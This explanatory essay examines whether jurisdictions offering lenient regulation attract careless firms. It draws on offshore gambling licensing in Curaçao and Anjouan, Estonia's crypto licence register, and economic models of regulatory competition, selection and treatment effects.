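# Do jurisdictions that compete for innovative firms attract the least careful ones?

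## What it means for a jurisdiction to attract the least careful firms

Curaçao is a self-governing Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. It has about 155,000 inhabitants and more than 600 gambling licences, according to *The island that drives the world's illegal betting* (2026), an investigation by Play the Game, an outlet that reports on corruption in sport. The licence holders run thousands of betting and casino websites for players in other countries. The licences do not cover gambling in Curaçao itself, according to *Who owns the casinos?* (2026), a Casino Secrets page by journalists who worked from the regulator's leaked files.

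An island that sells such licences competes with every other place that sells them, and one way to compete is to ask less of applicants. The question is whether asking less attracts companies that take less care than the rest of their industry. The same question arises outside gambling when governments use lighter rules to try to attract crypto exchanges, banks, self-driving car companies or frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models).

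### The offer and the firms that accept it

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms that could locate elsewhere. American company law is a current example. A company may register in any state without an office there, and that state's law then governs the duties its managers owe to shareholders. Companies have long favoured Delaware, but Nevada promises managers more protection from lawsuits. *Nevada v. Delaware*, an analysis on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, describes how Delaware, under pressure from Nevada, amended its law to reduce scrutiny of deals between a company and its insiders.

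A light-touch offer is a government's promise of fewer or looser requirements, made to attract firms. A lenient jurisdiction (a country, a state within a federation, an autonomous island) demands less of firms than its rivals do, and a strict one demands more. The difference can lie in the written rules or in their enforcement, so the written rules alone can mislead. For example, the gambling regulator on Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, issued what looked like much stricter obligations in January 2026. Industry sources saw no sign that the regulator, which had a handful of staff, was enforcing them, according to Play the Game's *Explosion in offshore licence providers is a key enabler of illegal betting* (2026).

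People disagree about whether such competition does good. *Regulatory Competition*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, credits it with more jobs and with cheaper, more efficient rules. *Tax competition and the race to the bottom*, from the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, argues that lax rules attract businesses that want to escape regulation elsewhere, and that everyone else is worse off as a result. Both can be true of the same offer, because a firm may leave a strict country to avoid a wasteful rule or to avoid a useful one that is expensive to follow, and its application doesn't show which.

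Researchers have mostly studied whether governments drive down each other's standards in a "race to the bottom", rather than which firms a jurisdiction attracts. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. A race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to shape their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux concluded that both conditions hold only rarely. Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, likewise found little evidence that regulation strongly influences where firms locate.

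Those findings leave open which firms accept a jurisdiction's offer. A lenient place can still attract many careless firms even if no other place copies it. And some of the firmest evidence Radaelli cites concerns where companies build plants, which are expensive to move, whereas an online casino can change its licence without moving its offices. Regulatory arbitrage, i.e. arranging where a business is based so that looser rules apply to the same activity, is far easier when changing base only requires a new licence.

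Care here means what a firm spends on preventing harm to its customers or to third parties. Outsiders can seldom see that spending, so they have to judge it by indicators, such as whether an exchange keeps its customers' money separate from its own or how often a listed company corrects its published accounts. These indicators do not measure harm. Companies in Nevada misreport their finances more often than companies elsewhere, but as Eldar (2017) points out in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, this does not by itself establish that Nevada's law hurts shareholders.

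The idea that an offer can draw the wrong takers is old in insurance, where it is called adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) explained it with used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons. In a later essay, *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), Akerlof traced the problem back to a horse trader's question: "if he wants to sell that horse, do I really want to buy it?" A licensing office could ask the same about each applicant. For a jurisdiction, adverse selection means that its offer disproportionately draws the firms it least wants, because it cannot tell them from the others.

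That final condition does not always hold. The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money examined dozens of Curaçao licence applications, and Curaçao Chronicle's *Investigation* summarises the pattern it found: the regulator's assessors identified potentially serious problems, the companies gave vague or incomplete answers, and the final recommendation was still that the licence could go ahead. A regulator that approves licences despite such warnings already has the relevant information. It may not mind the problems, in which case better screening tools would change little.

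### Selection and treatment

The claim that lenient places attract bad firms may mean that careless firms are overrepresented among the arrivals, that most of the arrivals are careless, or that ordinary firms become careless once they arrive. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, 100 of them careless. A small state offers light-touch regulation and 100 firms move there, 30 careless and 70 careful. Careless firms are 30% of the arrivals but only 10% of the industry, so the offer has attracted them disproportionately, even though most of the newcomers are careful firms that liked the lower fees or the quick paperwork.

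Now suppose that nobody inspects them, and that within two years 20 of the 70 careful firms have dismissed the staff who used to check customers' identities. Half of the state's firms are now careless. An outsider who counts at this point finds a rate of 50%, against 10% in the industry before anyone moved. Of that gap of 40 percentage points, 20 are the selection effect, the part of a lenient jurisdiction's bad record that comes from which firms chose it. The other 20 are the treatment effect, the part that comes from firms taking less care once they are under lenient rules. (A hospital poses the same puzzle: its death rate may be high because it admits the sickest patients or because it looks after them badly.)

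Selection and treatment require different responses. Selection can move careless firms without changing the total amount of carelessness in the world, although a strict home country might have reformed those 30 firms or shut them down. Treatment adds to the total. Screening applicants would help with the 30 but not with the 20 firms that were careful when they applied, for which the state would need inspectors.

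### The licences, and who bears the harm

A crypto exchange is a business where customers buy, sell and swap cryptocurrencies, and it usually holds the coins for them. A licence is a government's permission to run one, normally on condition that the exchange checks who its customers are and protects their money. Many exchanges serve people far from the place that licensed them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, covers these exchanges in *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026). Under the report's definition, a provider is offshore if it was created under one jurisdiction's laws and serves clients who live in another, with or without a physical presence in the first. In one investment fraud that Nigerian investigators traced, the money was finally cashed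 out at offshore exchanges, and a single wallet linked to a global exchange held about $600 million.

A remote gambling licence permits a company to take bets over the internet. A licence from a small offshore jurisdiction gives no right to operate in the countries where the players live. Play the Game explains that its value lies in appearances, because it reassures players and gives banks and payment companies a document to point to if a client turns out badly. On Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, the first application costs under €20,000 and gambling revenue is not taxed. For another €10,000, the seller can supply a nominee shareholder and director so that the real owners stay anonymous. The Comoros prohibits online gambling for its own residents, and licensees must block them.

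Anjouan had 1,500 registered licence holders by October 2026, according to *The great offshore gamble* (Evans, 2026). It is not certain that a government is offering these licences. Play the Game's industry sources describe the sellers as private businesses with no real connection to the local authorities, and *Comoros Calls Anjouan Licences Illegal and Asks UK for Help* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Comoros government now says the licences have no legal basis.

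An offshore company is registered in a place where it does no business and its owners do not live, often to save tax or keep the owners' names private. An offshore bank holds a licence to serve customers outside the licensing state. It can be set up without any existing banking business. *Fancy Gambian Paper* (2019), by the investigative reporting network OCCRP, describes a broker in Cyprus who advertised ready-made private offshore banks.

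In all of these businesses the customers live abroad, and so do most of the people who lose money when a firm cheats, collapses or launders the proceeds of a fraud. The licensing state collects fees, and its own voters are rarely harmed. Focus Gaming News' *Anjouan gambling regulator responds to global criticism of licensing regime* reports that the regulator accepts that its licences cannot override other countries' requirements. In practice, this leaves governments that had no say in choosing the operator to protect the players.

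The harm sometimes reaches the jurisdiction that hosts the firms. The Philippines outlawed its offshore gambling operators after some of their foreign workers were enslaved, tortured or murdered. The Isle of Man revoked licences after a scandal over Chinese criminals' use of its licensing system, because it feared that an international listing as high-risk would ruin its banking sector. With self-driving cars, the state that invites them faces the risk from the start, because the people they may hit are on its roads.

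Governments can respond with customer-location licensing, which requires a firm to hold a licence from the place where its customers are, wherever the firm is based. Great Britain does this for gambling, according to *Global approaches to tackling illegal gambling*, a guide from IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators. FATF found that 46% of jurisdictions license or register crypto providers according to the activity they carry out there, regardless of where the providers were created. A passport has the opposite effect because it lets a firm licensed in one member of a group of countries serve the whole group, so the most lenient member can end up setting the standard for the rest. A licensing state can also impose a substance requirement, which obliges licensed firms to have real staff, capital and management there. Play the Game's reporters found empty offices when they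 visited Curaçao.

### Four tests for any case

To judge whether a jurisdiction attracts the least careful firms, we first need to know which firms came and who owns them, and the public register is often not enough to tell us. Play the Game randomly checked companies with Anjouan licences and found hardly any trace of them; the few it could trace led to shell companies in secretive jurisdictions. Curaçao Chronicle's *Massive Leak Exposes Owners Behind Hundreds of Curaçao-Licensed Gambling Companies* recounts that it took a leak to connect roughly 800 owners with nearly 650 licensed companies. Without a list of this kind, nobody can say whether the notorious names are typical.

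Testing the claim also requires comparing how much care the arriving firms took with how much care similar firms that stayed away took. The measure of care has to work the same way for both groups. Counts of violations usually don't, because a lenient regulator looks for fewer violations and so finds fewer. For offshore gambling, even the size of the market is uncertain. Nordic researchers reviewed 32 studies and found no single reliable way to measure it, according to Focus Gaming News' *Study suggests Nordic gambling regulators still in the dark*.

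A gap in care could still be due to selection or treatment, and the best way to tell them apart is to check whether the carelessness preceded the move. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, did this for companies that moved their registration to Nevada. They found some evidence that these companies were already prone to accounting errors, but the test was weak because so few companies make such a move. Many firms have no earlier record because they were founded under the lenient rules, and for them the next best evidence is the record of the founders' previous businesses. A clean record does not rule out selection, because a firm may have been careful only while a strict regulator was watching and moved so that it could be less careful.

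The remaining test is whether firms left when the rules tightened. If leniency attracted them, they should leave when it ends, and the careless ones should leave first. Curaçao's new gambling law, in force since December 2024, set off an exodus, often to Anjouan. Inside World Football's *Anjouan provides go-to haven for world's regulation-adverse online bookies* reported a University of Bristol count of 825 active licences there by 2025. By April 2026 the exodus had apparently stopped and partly reversed. The departures suggest that rules mattered to these companies, but they don't show which ones were careless, because a small honest operator may also leave when the paperwork gets expensive. The returns are even harder to interpret. The new regime may have proved milder than operators had feared, or an Anjouan licence may have stopped impressing banks.

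All four tests depend on documented cases, and famous failures are heavily overrepresented among those. Reporters, prosecutors and parliaments write thousands of pages about an exchange that collapsed or a casino that kept its players' winnings, but hardly anyone writes about a lenient jurisdiction where the firms paid their fees and nothing much happened. If ten places made the same offer and two had scandals, a reader would learn about only those two and might conclude that such offers always lead to scandal. Play the Game counts more than twenty jurisdictions that issue offshore gambling licences, including Palau and Equatorial Guinea, yet most of the reporting concerns Curaçao and Anjouan.

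Cases chosen because they ended badly can show how a careless firm got in and what the licensing office knew at the time, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires data on every firm on a register, including those with uneventful records, and on a comparable set of firms under strict rules, some of which will also have failed.

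## Which firms move to a lenient regulator, in theory

A firm considering a move to a lenient jurisdiction weighs what it would save on compliance against what it would lose by giving up a stricter licence. Careless firms would usually save more, so people expect lenient jurisdictions to attract them, but these firms may also lose more by moving. Economists who have modelled the choice reach different conclusions, depending on what they assume about customers, regulators and firms.

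### A rule for moving

A simple rule, invented for illustration and not taken from any published model, shows what the expectation rests on. Suppose that a firm moves if

C − R + T > M

Here C is the compliance cost the firm escapes by moving. R is the value of a strict licence to the firm, for instance because customers trust it more or banks are more willing to open accounts for it. T is any gain from subsidies or lower taxes, and M is the cost of moving. All four are in millions of dollars over the life of a licence.

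In a simple example, a strict country has two firms. The careful one would check its customers and keep their money separate even if no law required it, so looser rules would save it only some paperwork, and its C is 2. The careless one does these things only because it has to and would drop them all, so its C is 10. For both firms, the strict licence is worth 3 (R), there is no tax gain (T = 0), and moving costs 1. C − R + T is −1 for the careful firm, which is less than the cost of moving, so it stays. It is 7 for the careless firm, so that firm moves. The lenient jurisdiction therefore attracts only the careless firm.

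Changing one term at a time gives quite different results:

| What changes | C − R + T, careful firm | C − R + T, careless firm | M | Who moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | −1 | 7 | 1 | Only the careless firm |
| A tax gain: T = 5 | 4 | 12 | 1 | Both |
| The strict licence has no value: R = 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 | Both |
| Moving is expensive: M = 8 | −1 | 7 | 8 | Neither |
| The rules follow the customer: C = 0 for both | −3 | −3 | 1 | Neither |

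A place that combines light rules with low taxes should therefore attract a more typical mix of firms than a place that offers only light rules. Real cases are harder to interpret because most offshore centres offer both, and a firm's arrival doesn't show which one attracted it.

R falls to zero when customers and banks treat all licences alike. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn built models of regulatory competition on this assumption. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, describe them as an application of the lemons problem: consumers cannot tell good regulation from bad, so governments set their standards too low. In the illustration, the strict licence is then worthless, so the careful firm moves for even a small saving on paperwork.

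An M of 8 would suit a manufacturer with a large plant. The last row of the table represents customer-location licensing, under which a firm that moved would give up a useful licence and save nothing. Moving saves nothing only if the customers' country can make a foreign firm comply, because a firm that ignores the rule avoids C.

In all five rows, a firm moves when its C is greater than R + M − T, which is 4 in the starting case. The two firms choose differently only when this sum is between 2 and 10. A tax gain of 5 lowers it to −1, so both firms move, and a moving cost of 8 raises it to 11, so neither does.

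The illustration also assumes that strict rules cost careless firms more, which is not always true. Suppose a strict country demands long reports but never checks them. A careful firm spends 6 on honest reports, while a careless firm spends 2 and makes the figures up. Now C − R + T is 3 for the careful firm and −1 for the careless one, so the careful firm leaves and the careless one stays. A country with strict rules but weak enforcement could lose its most careful firms this way, through no fault of the lenient jurisdiction they move to.

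### When most of the movers are careless

Attracting a disproportionate number of careless firms is much easier than attracting mainly careless firms. Let p be the share of an industry's firms that are careless, a the fraction of careless firms that move, and b the fraction of careful firms that move. The careless movers then make up p × a of the industry and the careful movers (1 − p) × b. The careless are in the majority if p × a is larger than (1 − p) × b, which is the same as

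a / b > (1 − p) / p

If 20% of firms are careless, they will be a majority of the firms that move only if they are more than four times (0.8 divided by 0.2) as likely to move as careful ones. Suppose that an industry has 1,000 firms, and that all 200 careless firms and 10% of the 800 careful firms move. The lenient jurisdiction receives 280 firms, 71% of them careless. If 30% of the careful firms had moved instead, the careless share would have been 45%, even though every careless firm had moved.

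The rarer careless firms are, the more likely they must be to move, relative to careful firms, to make up most of the arrivals. They must be more than 9 times as likely in an industry where 10% of firms are careless, and more than 19 times where 5% are. In the first section's imaginary small state, where the threshold was 9, careless firms were almost four times as likely to come as careful ones, so they were still a minority of arrivals. In a new industry where half of all firms are careless, they need only be slightly more likely to move.

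Departures also change the record of the country the firms leave. In the example with 280 movers, the strict country keeps 720 firms, all of them careful. Its share of careless firms has fallen from 20% to zero, although no firm has improved. Anyone comparing the two places at that point would overestimate what the strict rules had achieved.

### Good banks prefer a good regulator

In the invented rule, both firms value a strict licence equally, but much of the economic literature concerns firms that value it differently. Morrison and White (2009), in *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, modelled two economies whose bank regulators differ in skill. Regulators in this model face two problems. Some applicants for a bank licence are unsound (adverse selection), and even a sound banker may be tempted to run the bank badly once it holds other people's money (moral hazard).

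A regulator can vet applicants before licensing them. It can also set a capital requirement, which makes a bank's owners provide a minimum share of its funds, so that they lose their own money if it fails. *Crises and Capital Requirements in Banking*, an earlier paper by Morrison and White, showed that a regulator with a strong reputation for vetting needs capital requirements only against moral hazard, whereas a less competent regulator can use them to make up for poor vetting and therefore asks for more capital. In this model, unlike in most public debate, a high capital requirement is a bad sign, because it reveals that the regulator does not trust its own vetting.

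If bankers can take their capital abroad, a licence from the skilled regulator is worth more to them, because it shows that someone competent has vetted the bank and because the lower capital requirement lets them run a larger bank with the same money. Good bankers therefore go to the skilled regulator, and the weaker economy is left with the rest. Morrison and White call this the cherry-picking effect. It makes the weaker economy's banking sector smaller and less efficient.

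In this model, the weaker economy's banks are worse on average because good banks left or never opened there, even though no careless bank has moved. A researcher who looked only at new arrivals in the weaker economy would miss the effect. The sorting also comes from the regulator's skill, and the regulator with fewer good banks has the tougher written rule.

Governments often respond to such flows by calling for a "level playing field", meaning the same requirements everywhere. According to Morrison and White, the common standard has to be one that the weaker regulator can work with, so the skilled regulator must require more capital than its own banks need. Its banking sector shrinks, while the weaker economy's sector grows and improves. For the two economies together, the common standard is worth having if the regulators are similar in ability, because the skilled one then gives up little.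 If their abilities are very different, the loss is too large, and it is better to let each country set its own rules and accept the cherry-picking.

This conclusion is weaker when banks can hold licences in both countries. Morrison and White found that, if regulators award these licences well, the quality of multinational banks does not depend on which country licensed them first. Cherry-picking then harms only the local banks that fail to obtain a second licence.

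The model depends on bankers gaining something from a competent regulator's approval, which requires someone to notice which regulator gave it. Depositors choosing between two well-known financial centres might notice, but a gambler who sees an island's licence logo at the bottom of a casino's website probably won't. In that case, R is close to zero and good firms have little reason to prefer the better regulator.

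### Strict rules at home and weaker banks next door

Haufler and Maier reached a related result with a different model. It has two identical countries with identical regulators. Banks differ in how well they monitor their borrowers, and the model measures this skill by q, the probability that a loan succeeds. Borrowers cannot observe an individual bank's skill, but they know the average in each country.

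Banks lend out a mixture of deposits and their owners' capital. A bank repays its depositors only if its loans succeed. If they fail, the taxpayer compensates the depositors through deposit insurance. This makes deposits cheapest for the worst banks, which are the least likely to repay them. Owners' capital has no such subsidy. A bank stays in business only if

q × [r − (1 − k)] > ρ × k

where r is what borrowers repay per unit lent, k is the capital requirement and ρ is the cost of a unit of owners' capital. With r at 1.5 and ρ at 1.1 (numbers chosen here for illustration), a capital requirement of 10% closes every bank whose loans succeed less than 18% of the time. Raising the requirement to 20% moves that limit to 31%, if r stays the same. The average success rate of the country's loans rises from about 73% to 77%, because the weakest banks have gone.

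A higher requirement has two opposing effects on a country's banks. It makes their funding more expensive, which Haufler and Maier call the cost effect. It also improves their average quality, so borrowers will pay them more, which is the selection effect. The selection effect outweighs the cost effect if borrowers stand to lose a lot when a project fails, because they will then pay well for a reliable lender.

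If the cost effect is stronger, the strict country's banks lend less, and loans become scarcer across the region. Banks in the neighbouring country can then charge more, so some that were previously too weak to make a profit open. The neighbour ends up with a worse set of banks, which its taxpayers insure, even though it has changed none of its rules. If the selection effect is stronger, the strict country's banks expand and the neighbour's weakest banks close.

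Again, no bank has moved. The weak banks in the more lenient country are new local ones that would not have opened had the neighbour stayed lenient too. A bank's skill is fixed in the model, so the rules did not make any of them worse, and their poor quality is entirely a selection effect rather than a treatment effect. Haufler and Maier deliberately assumed fixed skill, whereas many other models of capital regulation let banks choose how much risk to take.

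Because a strict country can push some of the risk onto its neighbour's taxpayers, each government has a reason to set stricter requirements than the two would choose together. If governments care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers, the result is a "race to the top", with requirements higher than is best for the region as a whole. Haufler and Maier point to Switzerland, which imposed a core capital ratio of 10% on its largest banks when the international minimum was heading for 7%. The Swiss share of European bank lending rose from under 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015, while Germany's fell. This fits the selection effect, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the financial crisis, which hit different countries' banks very differently.

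### Banks that differ only in whether they can move

Leniency can also attract firms without sorting them by quality. The regulators of London, Hong Kong and Singapore all have an official duty to help their financial centre compete; Britain's bank regulator received its duty, as a secondary objective, in 2023. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England working paper by Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), examines how such duties affect the rules.

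The model has two countries and one kind of bank. Some banks will never leave their country, perhaps because their executives don't want to move their families, and the others will go wherever they make the most profit. The regulators cannot tell which banks are bluffing when they threaten to leave. Each regulator chooses a level of stringency, which includes its rules and how it enforces them. More stringency costs banks money but makes them less likely to fail. One regulator cares more about growth than the other does.

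The mobile banks all go to the country with the looser regime. In terms of the moving rule, the banks have the same C and R and differ only in M, so the movers are no more careless than the banks that stay. Their new country will still have more bank failures, because looser supervision makes every bank there riskier. An observer who saw its many newcomers and poor safety record might well conclude that it had attracted less careful banks, even though the whole difference in failures was a treatment effect.

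How far the regulators loosen their rules depends on how similarly they value growth and how many banks are mobile. If one values growth much more than the other, or if few banks are mobile, the more cautious regulator doesn't compete. It sets the rules it would have chosen for a closed economy and lets the mobile banks go. Its rival then has nobody to undercut, so it also keeps the rules it would have chosen anyway. If the two value growth more equally, both may set looser rules than these to win the mobile banks. Giving a growth duty to the more cautious regulator is therefore riskier than strengthening the duty of the one that already cares more about growth. The first change makes both compete harder, while the second makes the cautious regulator more likely to stop competing and tighten its rules.

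Cañón Salazar and colleagues also found that this competition never becomes a race to the bottom, which they define as a regulator making its rules exactly as loose as would maximise banks' profits. But the regulators in their model bear the cost of bank failures and take into account the profits of local borrowers, who gain from safer banks. A state that licenses companies to serve foreigners may have neither reason to hold back. The result therefore applies much better to London or Singapore than to an island where the licensed companies' customers all live abroad.

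### Firms that look for strict rules

Firms will move towards a strict licence if it is valuable enough. The legal scholar John Coffee and the economist René Stulz argued in 1999 that this is why companies from countries with weak investor protection list their shares in a stricter market. By accepting rules that would punish them for cheating, the companies persuade investors that they don't intend to cheat. Researchers have since tested this "bonding argument" on stock listings.

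*Regulations in Two Lemon Markets* (Shen, 2016) presents a model with two regulators. Good and weak companies want to sell shares, and investors cannot tell them apart. A regulator can force companies to disclose information. Disclosure reveals a company's true quality with some probability, and it costs more when that probability is higher.

In an invented example, a good company is worth 10 and a weak one 2. Listing in the strict market costs 2 and reveals a company's true value 80% of the time. Otherwise investors pay 10, because they believe that only good companies list there. A good company ends up with 10 − 2 = 8. A weak company can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 it would get at home, so it stays at home and investors' belief is correct. If the strict market revealed a company's value only half the time and charged 1 for a listing, a weak company could expect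 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 5. It would then list there too, and investors could no longer infer from a strict listing that a company is good.

As in Morrison and White's model, the good companies leave the lenient market and the weak ones stay. Shen found that this happens only if one economy has moderately more good companies than the other. If the two are very similar or very different, companies stay at home. The weaker economy could try to keep its good companies by tightening its rules, but that would burden all its other companies, so it may reasonably prefer to let the good ones go.

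Bonding works because investors cannot see quality directly. When everyone can see that an applicant is weak, the prediction can reverse. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) studied the owner of an idea who needs a certifier's approval to persuade others to adopt it, such as a company that wants its technology to become an industry standard. The owner chooses among certifiers, some of which care mostly about the owner's interests and others more about the users'. The chosen certifier studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, and the users then decide whether to adopt it.

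Suppose users adopt a technology only if they think it is at least 70% likely to work. Before testing, one technology looks 65% likely to work and another looks 40% likely. A friendly certifier endorses everything that works and half of what doesn't. After its endorsement, users think the stronger technology is 79% likely to work, so they adopt it, but they put the weaker one at only 57%. A tough certifier endorses everything that works and only a tenth of what doesn't, so its endorsement raises their estimate for the weaker technology to 87%. The owner of the weaker technology therefore has to go to the tough certifier. The owner of the stronger one prefers the friendly certifier, which is 83% likely to endorse it, compared with 69% for the tough one.

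The lenient certifier therefore attracts the better applicant. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found this pattern among bodies that approve technical standards. The friendlier the body was to the technology's owner, the better the standard tended to be. In the moving rule, R is now larger for the weaker firm. If the strict licence is worth nothing to the careful firm and 10 to the careless one, the careful firm moves (2 is more than 1) and the careless firm stays (0 is less than 1). A well-known bank might be able to operate from a lightly regulated island without losing a client, while a start-up with a doubtful past needs the strictest licence it can get. This holds only if customers know enough to be suspicious and the start-up cannot sell to them without convincing them.

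Some firms may also turn to a lenient regulator only after a strict one has refused them. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, found conditions under which sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that does not disclose whom it has rejected, and then go to an easier one if they fail. A lenient regulator in that position receives the firms that others rejected, even if every firm would have preferred the strict licence. If the other regulators published their refusals, it would at least know which applicants they had turned down.

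"Lenient" can also describe two different kinds of test. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2025) distinguishes how difficult a test is from how accurate it is. Two organisations compete for candidates who can apply to only one and want above all to get in. Good candidates prefer the more accurate test because bad luck is less likely to make them fail. But an organisation that makes its test harder must also be more forgiving towards those who do badly, or nobody will apply, and this appeals most to weak candidates. Both organisations therefore choose tests that are as accurate and as easy as possible, which catch the worst candidates but give little information about the rest.

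For licensing, this suggests that a regulator could drop demanding requirements and still attract good firms if it reliably kept out bad ones. A regulator that stopped checking applicants' answers would attract bad firms. If places are limited, however, competition leads to difficult tests. The result also assumes that an organisation loses something whenever it admits a bad candidate, but a licensing office that collects the same fee from every applicant may lose nothing.

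The hints from American banks, which can choose among several regulators, are mixed. New banks with the least independent boards tended to choose the strictest regulator, according to the University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators*. But Rezende (2014) found that banks that switched regulators received better ratings and then failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Both findings could be true if a new bank needs a strict regulator's reputation to win its first customers and an established bank no longer does.

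## Estonia's crypto licences, 2017 to 2026

These theories can be checked against Estonia's whole register of crypto firms. The country, which has about 1.3 million people, began licensing such firms in November 2017 and had licensed 1,308 by the end of 2019, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *A Survey of Service Providers of Virtual Currency* (2020). The unit, a government agency that fights money laundering, issued the licences and supervised the firms. It also sent questionnaires to licence holders in 2019 and 2021, so there are records of ordinary firms as well as notorious ones.

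### A licence that was hard to refuse

Estonia was the first EU country with a crypto licence, but in some ways the 2017 law that created it was looser than the one it replaced. Estonia had applied its money-laundering rules to crypto firms since 2008. The new law dropped earlier restrictions and required firms to identify a one-off customer only if the transaction was worth at least €15,000. Firms needed no licence to swap one cryptocurrency for another.

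Applicants did not need an office, staff or customers in Estonia, and the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit could not legally reject them for having no connection with the country. *Tales from the Crypto* (Laine, Kund and colleagues, 2023), an investigation by Estonian, Lithuanian and Polish reporters, found that rejected applicants sued and that the unit repeatedly lost. The unit's *The Risks Related to Virtual Asset Service Providers in Estonia* (2022), which reports on the second questionnaire, says many firms later admitted that they had applied in Estonia only because the licence was easy and cheap to get.

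Foreigners could arrange nearly everything from abroad. E-residency, a digital identity that Estonia issues to people who live elsewhere, let them set up and run an Estonian company online. In early 2020 about 35% of the licensed firms had at least one e-resident among their owners or managers. By 2021 nearly 75% of licence holders had a link to a company-service firm, which registers companies for clients and supplies them with addresses and directors.

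Of the 1,644 firms that had ever held a licence, Laine and colleagues traced 668 to three company-service firms. The owner of one such business, with 69 crypto clients, told them that entrepreneurs needed to be able to advertise that they had a licence. When asked, he said that some of these clients had probably planned from the start to defraud their customers.

Few countries licensed crypto firms at the time, so many of these companies weren't escaping a stricter licence. They came to Estonia so that they could advertise themselves as licensed in the EU. In Lerner and Tirole's model, doubtful applicants needed a tough certifier, but Estonia endorsed such firms without testing them, and customers abroad were unlikely to notice. Famous exchanges had less use for an Estonian licence. At the end of 2021, none of the world's 30 largest exchanges held one, although that doesn't show that they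 were more careful.

### The local presence that firms could rent

According to the first questionnaire, sent in late 2019, 280 firms had started business. Only 16 of them sent the unit a suspicious-transaction report that year, which is a warning that a customer or a payment might involve crime. Of the 43 largest firms, the unit could identify just two with real operations and owners in Estonia. More than half of the firms with an exchange licence shared 20 registered addresses.

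Estonia tightened the law in March 2020. A firm now needed its headquarters, a place of business and a contact person for the unit in the country. Its owners and managers needed a good business reputation, and the firm had to identify every customer, whatever the amount. Existing firms had until 1 July to comply. Between March and July the unit cancelled 1,296 licences held by 705 firms, and in September it reported that the amendments had quickly brought significant results.

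Sixteen months later the unit concluded that they had not achieved their purpose. In the summer of 2021 it had sent its second questionnaire to all 603 firms with a valid licence, and 513 had replied. Of these, 173 had not begun trading and 87 had handled less than €2,000. It analysed the remaining 253.

From July 2020 to July 2021 these 253 firms handled €20.3 billion, about 8.5 times the 2019 annual rate, although slightly fewer firms were active than before. Fifteen firms handled more than 85% of the total, and about 0.6% of those 15 firms' clients lived in Estonia. The 15 together employed 27 people there and paid roughly €1 million in Estonian taxes over 21 months. As with offshore gambling, most of the people at risk lived outside the licensing state, but Estonia earned little in return.

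The 2020 reform failed because licence holders could buy what it required from company-service firms. According to the study's summary, about two thirds of the licence holders had first registered at four addresses in Tallinn, but the main text gives nearly five sixths. The study's counts for the four addresses total 426 firms, or 71% of the 603 that received the questionnaire.

One contact person often served many companies, and many contact people could not explain how to recognise a suspicious transaction. Three firms shared a board member whose CV described a career in preventing money laundering at large banks. The unit had already licensed all three when it interviewed the board member in 2021 and discovered that this career history was false. Laine and colleagues found a taxi driver in deep debt, a welder, an unemployed plumber and a resident of social housing who between them had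 been directors or compliance officers of more than 60 crypto firms.

Firms could meet Estonia's new substance requirement with a rented address and someone paid to lend their name, which cost far less than a real compliance department. The reform therefore raised the price of a licence without making it much more expensive to be careless.

### How careless were they?

When the unit counted in 2021, nearly 75% of the 253 active firms had filed no suspicious-transaction reports. A firm with a handful of customers may have an innocent reason for filing none. The lack of reports is harder to excuse among the 15 largest firms, four of which filed none and another five fewer than six. The unit also found deficiencies in every firm it inspected.

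Like crypto firms, firms in some other Estonian sectors rarely filed reports. In 2022 Estonia had 321 licences for company-service firms, but only eight of these firms filed reports, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's yearbook (2023). Only a third of gambling operators were reporting actively. Low reporting was therefore partly a wider Estonian problem, so it can't by itself show that the crypto licence had attracted unusually careless firms.

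The January 2022 study is also inconsistent about how many firms were sound. Its summary first says that most had understandable business plans, experienced teams and adequate risk controls. It ends by saying that only "many" did, shortly after concluding that most firms' checks were significantly insufficient for the volume of business they handled. The inspections and the missing reports fit the less favourable account better, but the study gives no figure for either.

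### The 2022 law and the shrinking register

In March 2022 Estonia began to require things that firms could not rent as easily. Firms needed much more share capital, an external audit, a certified internal auditor, better IT systems and managers who understood the business. They also had to follow the "travel rule", which requires a provider to send information about the payer and the recipient with each transfer. A firm could no longer keep an unused licence by declaring a temporary pause.

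Existing firms had until 15 June 2022 to show that they complied. Only 135 applied to renew their licences by then, according to Sorainen, a law firm that advised some of the applicants. The unit went through the files and interviewed managers. *Estonia's Licensed Crypto Firms Drop 80% under New Regulatory Regime* (Oladipupo, 2023) reported that the unit found board members who did not know they had been appointed, forged CVs, and business plans that overlapped between companies.

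Estonia had 489 crypto licences on 15 March 2022, when the law took effect, and 100 on 1 May 2023. Firms gave up nearly 200 of the 389 that disappeared, and the unit revoked about as many. The starting figure looks odd, because the unit had counted only 381 licences at the end of 2021 and had issued only 86 new ones that year.

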